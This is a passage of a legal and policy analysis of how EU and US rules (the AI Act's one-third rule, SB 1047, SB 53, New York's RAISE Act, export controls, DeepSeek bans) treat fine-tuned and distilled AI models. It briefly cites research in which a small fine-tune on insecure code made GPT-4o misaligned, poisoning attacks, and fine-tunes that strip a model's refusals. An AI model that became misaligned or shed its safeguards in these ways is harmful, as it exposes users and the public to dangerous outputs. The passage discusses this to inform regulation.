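According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft rule had a second trigger for the upper tier, under which a modifier would also have become a provider if its work brought the combined compute of the original and the modification above 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They approved of this trigger because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the threshold by dividing development among themselves. The final rules on modifiers leave it out. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and three companies in turn each add 30% of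 the total so far. The last version has taken about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but no company has crossed the one-third line if each compares its work with the version it received. The Commission could still find that one of them had made a significant change, since one third is only an indicator.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third rule in 2026. Parliament and the member states amended the Act that year through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. The main changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, but none concerns how the Act classifies general-purpose models.

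### Which compute counts

The European Commission counts training compute differently depending on whether a model has systemic risk. For a model without it, only the operations that directly contribute to changing the weights count. For a model with systemic risk, or when assessing whether a model has it, the developer must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

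The difference is largest for synthetic data, which is training data that a model has generated. The wider count covers the compute used to generate this data, even samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because finding the ten required generating the rest. The count excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because a developer who collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which of it came from a model.

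The wider count also covers the training of any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model, for instance by merging two models. Several things stay out of it:

- safety tests and other evaluations that do not improve the model;
- failed experiments that taught the developer something but whose results it discarded;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
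- the training of the teacher in distillation.

The last exclusion can be very large. Suppose a teacher with one trillion weights generates 100 billion tokens, and a developer selects 10 billion of them to train a student with 10 billion weights. Training the student takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so producing the data takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, over 300 times as much. The wider count includes both the student's training and the data generation if the data is private, while the narrower count includes only the student's training. Neither includes the teacher's training, even if that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and supplied most of what the student learned.

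There are reasons to exclude a teacher's compute from its student's total. A developer may not know how much compute another company used to train the teacher, and if students inherited that compute, even a small, weak one would exceed the threshold whenever its teacher did. But the exclusion means the presumption doesn't account for distillation, an obvious way for a model to acquire capability. Hacker and Holweg propose that regulators treat a model distilled from one above the threshold as equally capable unless there is evidence to the contrary. That would add a test of descent to the compute test and put the burden of proof on the developer who used the teacher. At present, the Commission would have to rely on the functional definition or on designation to cover such a model.

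### Later training by the original developer

The one-third rule never applies to a model's original provider. In the European Commission's interpretation, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Any change the provider makes afterwards, or pays someone else to make, leaves it the same model, even after release.

The Commission defines a model broadly because developers work in overlapping stages. They may distil a model, compress it or merge several versions, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A broad definition also prevents a provider from avoiding its duties by renaming an updated version. The provider must assess systemic risk and keep adding up the compute throughout the model's life. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP before release and the same company later uses another 2 × 10^24 on it, the total passes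 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. A different company could use the same amount on the same model without becoming a provider under the indicator, because 2 × 10^24 is only 22% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold.

One drawback is that very different products can count as one model. In *Enforcement day is here!*, a review of providers' published training-data summaries, AIAL reasoned that OpenAI might not have to publish a separate summary for its Sol model if Sol is based on its Luna model. AIAL intends to treat such models as separate in its own assessments, given how advanced both are. That seems reasonable for a reader who wants to know what went into each product, but the Commission defines a model differently.

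It can also be unclear who made a modification. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the original company counts as the modifier, the one-third rule does not apply and the company's existing duties cover the change.

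### A fine-tune that uses 0.2% of the original compute

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model in the upper tier. The one-third threshold for a company that modifies it to become a provider is then about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A second company fine-tunes the model with 10^23 FLOP, which is 0.2% of the original compute and less than a hundredth of the threshold. The table compares this fine-tuning with two larger modifications.

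| Compute of the modification (FLOP) | Share of the original | Above the line if the original's compute is known (1.7 × 10^25)? | Above the fallback line (3.3 × 10^24)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.2% | No | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | 10% | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

Even the smallest of these is a substantial project. If the model has 500 billion weights, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train it on about 33 billion tokens. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that Betley and colleagues used to make GPT-4o misaligned probably contained about a ten-thousandth as much text. To reach the one-third threshold, the second company would need about 5.6 trillion tokens, more than most companies could collect for a specialised purpose.

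The Commission also expects a developer to use roughly the same 10^23 FLOP to train a complete general-purpose model. A company that used slightly more than this to train a new language model would probably become a provider in the lower tier. If it instead used that compute to improve a model from the upper tier, it would probably end up with a much more capable model but none of a provider's duties. This is partly reasonable, because the original provider has already documented and tested most of what the company is using, but nobody has to test what the company changed.

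### Why the Commission set the line so high

In its published Q&A, the European Commission says it wanted most developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. Many are small companies that adapt a model to one industry and could not easily carry out a systemic risk assessment. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking, since companies may spend more on modifications in future.

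In the guidelines, the Commission also reasons that when a modification exceeds the one-third threshold, the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how it would change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, or at least that its own assessment should cover them. That is fair for some changes. For example, any developer that releases weights can expect someone to fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

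The one-third rule is less fair when a small change has a surprising effect. Nobody would have predicted from the size of Betley and colleagues' dataset that the model would become misaligned. Hacker and Holweg cite such results, along with attacks that corrupt a model with small amounts of training data, as evidence against any rule based only on the size of a change. They also imagine an organisation that fine-tunes an upper-tier model on hate speech. If the organisation does not become a provider, it has no duty to assess or reduce the systemic risks, and the original provider may not know that the modified model exists.

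The guidelines' wording allows for such cases, because the underlying test is whether the change is significant, and a small fine-tune can change systemic risk significantly. But in its answers to common questions, the Commission treats the indicator almost as a rule, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines describe exceptions in both directions for the 10^23 threshold but none for the one-third line, so a modifier below that line can reasonably assume that it is not a provider. That certainty is valuable to a small company, which under the Analogue Act would have had to guess how a jury would decide.

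### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

Hacker and Holweg wrote about the draft guidelines, which had the same one-third figure. They considered treating every fine-tune as significant until tests show otherwise, but concluded that this would burden small companies too heavily. They would keep the one-third line and add consequence scanning, a structured check, borrowed from engineering, of what could go wrong because of a modification. If the check revealed major risks, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used.

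Under this test, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually create no new duties, while fine-tuning on hate speech would. The test can also apply to changes that involve no training, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a company connects a model to documents that the model consults when answering. Connecting it to ordinary corporate files would not normally make the company a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. The modifier's duties would match the risk, so it would take on the upper tier's duties only if the change affected systemic risk.

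Hacker and Holweg would then divide the work between the two companies, in a scheme they call federated compliance. The original provider would test the base model under general conditions with standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. Somebody would keep a copy of the unmodified base so that, if the modified model produced something harmful, investigators could give the base the same prompt and see whether the fault was already there. They also recommend a database of models and their modifications, and simpler procedures for small companies.

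The division is sensible, because each company would test what it knows best. The scan is less convincing as a legal test. A modifier would be judging its own work and would have a financial interest in finding no major risk. Experts could also disagree about what counts as "major", just as they do about "substantially similar". And a scan that considers where the data came from might pass a dataset with unexpected effects, which is the problem that led Hacker and Holweg to reject a pure compute rule. Only testing the modified model could reveal such effects, and they hoped to spare most small companies that expense.

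The legal basis is uncertain too. Article 25 of the Act makes a company a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, but the article does not mention general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg apply it to those models by analogy and accept that only the Court of Justice can settle whether this is correct. Their proposal might work better as an amendment to the guidelines, which the Commission can change without new legislation.

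Comparing a modified model with its base would not always identify who was responsible either. Suppose the base model contains the knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen but refuses to share it, and a fine-tune using little compute removes the refusal. Only the modified model would answer a prompt asking for the instructions, so the comparison would suggest that the modifier was responsible. Yet the dangerous knowledge came from the original provider, who could have left it out of the training data or declined to release the weights.

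## US state laws and export rules on derivative models

Under the EU's one-third rule, regulators compare a modification with the model it started from. Since 2023, American legislators and officials have tried several other approaches to derivative models, including a test of how well a model performs and a rule that counted a teacher model's training compute towards its student's. Most were dropped, vetoed or never enforced, and the state laws that remain define a frontier model almost entirely by its training compute.

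### An order that covered what a model could become

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" by combining a structural test with a functional one. The model needed at least tens of billions of weights and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control. A model that could not yet do this still counted if someone could easily modify it to do so.

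The "easily modified" provision deals with derivatives by regulating the original. Suppose a model refuses to discuss dangerous pathogens, and a day of fine-tuning removes the refusal. The original met the definition before anyone fine-tuned it, so its developer could not argue that only the modified version was dangerous. The Analogue Act has no such provision, so a harmless compound doesn't become an analogue just because a chemist could easily turn it into a drug, although separate, milder rules cover some of the chemicals used to make drugs.

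The order did not define "easily". A developer might have had to fine-tune its own model to find out what others could make it do, and the result would have depended on how hard the developer tried. The minimum number of weights was a cruder test, because it excluded a distilled student with 8 billion weights however much the student had learned from its teacher.

In practice, compute would have decided most cases. Until the Commerce Department wrote detailed technical conditions, the order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An order of June 2026 again defines models by capability. The 10^26 figure outlasted the original order because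 state legislators copied it.

### California's clause on similar performance

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. An early version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it also covered any model that could "reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities" on commonly used benchmarks. A later version specified that "similar" meant similar to a model that would have been trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

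The California clause is probably the closest an AI bill has come to an analogue clause. Like the Analogue Act, it extended a rule from a defined thing to others that resembled it. But it required only similar performance, whereas most courts applying the Analogue Act also require a similar structure. The state would not have had to compare two models' weights or prove that one came from the other. The clause would have covered distilled models, fine-tuned copies and independently trained models if they performed well enough.

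The clause was meant to account for better training methods. If developers learned to get the same performance from 10^25 FLOP, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss the new models, but the performance clause would still cover them. Fixing the comparison at 2024 kept the standard from rising as the field advanced, whereas the EU's standard does rise because it compares models with "the most advanced models".

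However, developers had to compare their models with one that did not yet exist. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, according to Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). In 2024 a developer would have had to estimate such a model's scores by extrapolating from smaller models, and then forecast its own model's scores before training. The chemists in the XLR-11 trial, by contrast, could examine JWH-018. Later developers could have examined real models, but they would still have had to choose one as the standard, because models trained with the same compute can perform differently.

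The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the performance clause in mid-2024 with a requirement that a model both exceed 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, calls this "The Big Flip" and blames industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill. This is a critic's account, but it fits with a report on Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, that the cost figure was meant to exclude models developed by small companies. Under the performance clause, small companies could eventually have afforded to train a covered model as methods improved and training costs fell. A start-up would then have had to compare its model with the standard, rather than just check its budget against the cost threshold.

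The text that replaced the performance clause gave more certainty, but as compute got cheaper, a model would have needed more of it to be covered. Foley & Lardner (2024) estimated that training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million, so the two thresholds initially covered much the same models. But the price of compute tends to fall. If it halved, training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost $50 million, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applied. The performance clause would instead have covered models that needed less and less compute.

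### Fine-tuning in the vetoed bill

The final version of California's SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Orrick (2024) described the compute figure in July 2024, before the cost figure appeared. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) explains that anyone who trained or fine-tuned a model above the bill's thresholds counted as its developer. A company could therefore take on a developer's full duties for a model it had only fine-tuned.

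At Foley & Lardner's price for compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $30 million, so California's compute threshold would have been harder to reach than its cost threshold until prices fell by two thirds. The compute threshold was a fixed amount, unlike the EU's, which is one third of the original model's compute. California's threshold equaled 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 3% for one trained with 10^27.

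Smaller changes produced what the bill called a "covered model derivative". This category included:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had altered without fine-tuning it;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold;
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

This was a descent test that left responsibility with the original developer, who would have had to take reasonable care that neither the covered model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Under the EU rule, a small fine-tune usually creates no new provider. California would have gone further by making the original developer expressly consider what others might do with its model. That was reasonable for foreseeable changes, such as removing the model's refusals, but it was a heavy burden on developers of open-weight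 models, who cannot supervise the people who download them.

A distilled student model did not fall into any of these categories, because it is not a copy of its teacher. The early performance clause could have covered a student as capable as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The final bill covered a student only if its own training exceeded the compute and cost thresholds, and training at that scale would defeat much of the purpose of distillation.

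California's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The Second Circuit regretted in *Roberts* that Congress had not set up a similar arrangement for drugs. Such an arrangement would let officials correct the thresholds in advance and announce the changes to everyone at once, instead of leaving each case to a jury.

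Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. The deleted performance clause would have partly addressed this objection, since it covered cheaper models with similar general ability. It would not have covered a small model that was excellent at biology but poor at everything else, because such a model would have scored badly on general benchmarks.

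### SB 53 and another company's model

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires less of developers. They must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and widely adaptable) that "was trained using" more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

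A company that uses a little compute to fine-tune somebody else's frontier model probably does not become a "frontier developer", the party on which the duties fall. In the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The original training counts towards a model's total, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 10^23 is above the threshold, but the company that fine-tuned it has used only 10^23. One could argue that the company also "used" the original compute by building on the weights, but that reading is strained and would make almost every hobbyist who altered such a model a frontier developer.

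The table applies the more natural reading to four cases.

| Original training (FLOP) | Later training (FLOP) | Who does the later training | Is the result a frontier model? | Who is a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | The same company | Yes | That company |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Another company | Probably | Nobody |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^23 | Another company | Probably | Only the original company |
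| 2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Another company | Yes | Both companies |

In the second case, the combined training produces a frontier model, but neither company counts as a frontier developer because neither has used more than 10^26 FLOP. Two companies could therefore divide the work to avoid being covered by the law. The EU's final guidelines leave a similar gap.

The answer may change if the company doing the fine-tuning has also trained its own frontier model. That company is already a frontier developer, and frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. On that reading, a leading laboratory that fine-tuned a rival's open-weight model and released the result would have to publish a report, while a start-up that made the same change would not. This is odd if the law aims to identify dangerous models,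 but it makes more sense if the law aims to concentrate duties on companies that can afford them. The strictest duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 may still require the original developer to consider derivatives. "Deploying" a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, so releasing the weights counts. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If a developer can foresee that people will strip the safeguards from a released model, its framework arguably ought to address that. But unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not mention derivatives by name, and a developer could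 plausibly argue that the person who modified the model caused the harm.

Regulators could still influence some of these answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists which companies should be subject to such policies as one of the choices California makes as it begins to implement the law.

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's RAISE Act initially mentioned distillation explicitly, which neither California text did. The clause that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn described was in the version that legislators passed in June 2025. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the definition also included models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

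According to The National Law Review, the clause required a student model to descend from a frontier model, be smaller than its teacher and have similar capabilities. A student that failed any one of these tests was not covered. This excluded a student as large as its teacher and, arguably, one that had learned only its teacher's skill in chemistry. The clause also excluded students that were cheap to produce, whatever they could do. The descent requirement gave developers some warning that the clause might apply, since a company usually knows whose outputs it trained on. The similar-capabilities requirement excluded weak students, which a pure descent test would have covered.

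The clause was narrower than it looked because the act imposed duties only on "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause mainly affected big laboratories that distilled their own models into cheaper products or copied from one another.

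Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost threshold, and replaced the spending test for developers with California's revenue test.

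Hochul's complaint concerned the whole bill, so it does not show that she found the distillation clause itself too vague. The phrase "similar capabilities" would certainly have caused arguments, but the clause may have disappeared simply because the amendments adopted California's wording throughout and California had nothing like it. Uniform definitions save companies from working out several sets of rules. However, every state that adopts a definition also adopts its weaknesses, and states have less room to experiment with better rules.

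Illinois's SB 315 and the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, match California's definition, according to Maldonado, who argues that such definitions are both too broad and too narrow. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which may be unremarkable by then. Developers can also make a capable model cheaply by distilling or compressing a larger one. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal AI standards centre write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would restore the functional test that California abandoned, but an expert body would decide what counts as similar.

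### The 2025 export rule and published weights

The most detailed American rule on derivatives was an export regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published those weights. Officials reasoned that weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, so a single leak could spread a model around the world. The rule exempted exports to companies based in 18 allied countries and territories if those companies took specified security measures. For companies based elsewhere, the government would normally refuse a licence.

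Published weights were exempt however much compute the model's training had used. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models to users such as small research groups and translation companies outweighed the risks for now. Awkwardly, a developer needed a licence to send weights privately to one foreign company but not to publish them for everyone. Few developers would have given away such a valuable model just to avoid a licence, but the exemption made a model's status depend on whether its owner published the weights. In *R v Chapman*, the status of laughing gas likewise depended on how people supplied it.

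The exemption also covered closed models built on published ones, up to a limit on additional training. The regulation's introduction set this limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher, but the operative text, which would normally prevail, set it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%.

The reference amount was not the compute used to train the particular model that someone had modified. It was the number of operations needed, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published one. If that number is M, the limit on additional training was

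L = max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × M)

A related exemption covered any closed model trained with fewer than M operations, because an adversary would have no reason to steal a model weaker than one it could download. A model trained from scratch therefore needed a licence only if its training compute reached the larger of 10^26 operations and M. L is always a quarter of that larger number. The operative figure of 2.5 × 10^25 fits this pattern, so the introduction's 2 × 10^25 is probably a mistake.

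For example, if the best published model would take 2 × 10^26 operations to reproduce, M is 2 × 10^26 and L is 5 × 10^25. A company could take a published model, add 4 × 10^25 operations of private training and export the result without a licence. If it added 6 × 10^25, it would need a licence, provided the combined training also reached the general threshold. A typical fine-tune would use far fewer operations than either amount.

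The rule expressed M as an amount of compute, but M depended on capability, as measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The export rule used similar performance to exclude models, whereas the early version of SB 1047 had used it to cover them. The comparison was also easier to make under the export rule, because anyone could test the best published model. Exporters could rely on official guidance or ask the government to classify a model, which an American drug seller unsure about an analogue cannot do. To give exporters certainty, the rule also provided that M should not fall as training methods improved.

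### Counting the teacher's compute

The export rule also dealt with distillation, in a technical note on counting operations. The note applied if more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single other model. The developer then had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train that model.

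Suppose training a closed teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations, generating private data with it took 10^23, and training a student model entirely on that data took 10^24. The export rule would have counted slightly over 2 × 10^26 operations for the student, almost all from training the teacher. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training, so it would count only 1.1 × 10^24. If the teacher had been open-weight, the export rule would also have counted 1.1 × 10^24.

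In effect, this was a test of descent measured in compute. The rule treated fine-tuned versions and earlier saved copies of the teacher as one model, so a developer could not get below 10% by dividing the work among near-identical teachers. If several closed models supplied the data, only the one with the most training compute counted. The developer had to count each operation only once, even if two teachers had learned from the same earlier model.

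A developer could still have avoided the note by limiting the teacher's private outputs to 9% of the training operations, even if the student learned most of its useful skills from that 9%. Publishing the generated data first would also have worked, since the note covered only unpublished data. A company that published the student's weights needed no licence.

The note could also cover too much. A tiny student model that had learned little would inherit all of its teacher's operations and might need a licence despite being weaker than models anyone could download. The introduction stated that closed models less powerful than the best open one would need no licence, but the operative exemption compared operations rather than performance. Read literally, it would not cover a weak student with a large inherited total. The same problem probably helps explain why the European Commission left teachers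 out.

A controlled model also remained controlled after fine-tuning. The rule covered weights that foreign companies produced using advanced chips made with American technology, and it specified that these weights stayed under American jurisdiction after further training on other hardware. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, did not change their status. No state law contains a comparable provision.

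### A rule that stayed on the books

Nobody ever had to apply these calculations, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement only began the process of rescinding the rule, though many accounts treat it as the end. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued a year later, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" even though officials were acting as if it no longer existed.

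The formal repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns foreign companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the rule removed the export category for model weights. For the 18 months in between, closed weights had much the same status as grey-market drugs, because a developer could export them knowing that the government would not enforce the licence requirement, but had to trust officials not to change their minds.

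## Bans on Chinese models and the problem of tracing their derivatives

Compute thresholds apply to models regardless of origin. Since late 2025, US legislators and officials have also restricted models by origin, because they distrust some Chinese developers and the government they answer to. These restrictions are descent tests. Drafters have to decide whether a ban on one company's models extends to versions that other companies have altered, and enforcers have to find out which products contain those versions.

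### The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek

In December 2025, Congress included a ban on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its annual defence act. Section 1532, listed in the public AI law database AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices. It also forbids contractors to use such AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department", though they can still use DeepSeek in the rest of their business.

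The ban covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also covers any AI or successor AI developed by High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, or by any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake.

Other Chinese developers fall into a separate category, the "covered artificial intelligence company". This includes AI companies domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, those under the unmitigated influence of one of these countries, and those on certain US government lists. Congress told the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against any of their AI that poses a national security risk, and contractors have to stop using only the AI that this guidance names. The statute therefore bans DeepSeek directly but leaves Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models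 to the Secretary. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, overstates the ban by merging the two categories into a single definition of covered AI, which would make models from every Chinese company off limits to defence contractors.

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, security testing, military operations or mission-critical work, so the Pentagon can still study DeepSeek's models.

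Contractors have a strong reason to read the ban broadly. Freshfields expects the government to make them certify that they comply, with liability under the False Claims Act if the certificate is wrong. That act penalises people who knowingly make false claims for government money, and treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. A contractor that never asks what an AI product is built on therefore risks liability. A drug seller who doesn't ask what is in a packet is better protected, because *McFadden* requires prosecutors to prove actual knowledge.

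### Whether "developed by" covers a derivative

If an American company runs an unmodified copy of a DeepSeek model on its own computers, the ban plainly applies, because DeepSeek developed the model. The ban applies even though the data stays in the United States.

A fine-tuned version is harder to classify. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. A contractor could argue that Perplexity developed R1 1776. The word "successor" does not settle the question, because the ban's wording most naturally covers only successors that DeepSeek itself developed. Congress probably added the word to cover DeepSeek's later models, although Freshfields warns that nobody yet knows how broadly officials or courts will interpret it.

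There is a good argument that the ban covers such versions anyway, because a contractor who runs a fine-tuned model is also running most of what DeepSeek made. This is literally true if the second company used LoRA, since it then developed only a small correction to DeepSeek's frozen weights. Morris and colleagues trained just 13 numbers to fine-tune a model, and a court would be reluctant to hold that a change that small had turned DeepSeek's model into somebody else's.

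However, when Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, in the defence act for 2019, it also covered systems that used such equipment as a "substantial or essential component". Section 1532 has no such phrase. It extends the ban through High Flyer's investments, which suggests that the drafters were thinking more about who owns a developer than about what happens to its weights. A court would probably still treat a light fine-tune as covered, but this becomes less certain as the second company does more of the training.

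Distillation seems to fall outside the ban. If an American company trains a new model on DeepSeek's outputs, the new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, and in ordinary English the American company developed it. The ban does cover the versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on outputs from R1 and released. DeepSeek developed those versions, even though Meta, an American company, did most of the training.

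The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used broader wording when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American fine-tune of a DeepSeek model clearly fits that description. A distilled student may fit it too, since its developer used DeepSeek's model to produce the training data. But on that reading, the order would also cover an accounting program whose developers used DeepSeek to write some of the code, which seems to pose little of the risk that DHS described.

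The table compares the two wordings.

| Model | Section 1532 ("developed by") | DHS order ("developed using") |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own model, on an American company's servers | Covered | Covered |
| An American company's light fine-tune of that model | Probably covered | Covered |
| An American company's student, trained on that model's outputs | Probably not covered | Arguably covered |
| DeepSeek's fine-tune of an American model | Covered | Covered |

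The DHS order has a release date of 24 July 2026 but appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, only on 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. If that period began on the release date, it ended four weeks before the public notice, so a company selling a product built on DeepSeek may have learned of the order too late to ask an agency to request an exception. The order does not apply to private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

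### A public list and a way off it

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has instead proposed a published list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). ThePrint's *US lawmakers propose to introduce ‘No Adversarial AI Act’* reported that a bipartisan group planned to introduce the bill in both houses. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews supply-chain risks in government purchasing, would have 60 days to list all AI that a foreign adversary has "produced or developed". The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and the council would update it at least every 180 days.

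Agencies would then have to "review and consider" listed AI for removal, a weaker duty than the one in section 1532. They could also approve exceptions for much the same purposes as the Pentagon's waivers.

The owner of a listed product could apply to have it removed by certifying, with supporting information, that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it. The council would have to check this and certify it too. Origin would be the only ground for removal, so a Chinese model would stay on the list even if its owner proved that it was harmless. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the compute threshold.

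A list would let contractors look up a product, and each decision would apply to everyone, as when the DEA adds a drug to a schedule. But a fine-tuned version with a new name would not appear on it until the council learned of it, and companies release new models much more often than every 180 days. If the council did list an American company's fine-tune, the company could apply for removal by arguing that it had developed the product itself. The council would then face the same question that section 1532 leaves to the courts, although the company would have to provide the evidence.

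The June 2025 text also has a drafting problem. It defines a "foreign adversary" as a country and uses a different term, "foreign adversary entity", for companies that are based in such a country, controlled by it or at least 20% owned by its companies or citizens. The clause that creates the list uses only the first term. Read literally, it would cover AI developed by the Chinese state but not AI developed by DeepSeek, a private company, which cannot be what Moolenaar intended.

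### Composer 2 and Airbnb's customised Qwen

In November 2026, Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen compared Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion replacing. They argued that AI is harder to trace because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

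Anysphere did much of this with Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, which it built on Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and sold under its own name. The committees found that the connection "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Customers could not have learned of it from the product's name or the seller's nationality.

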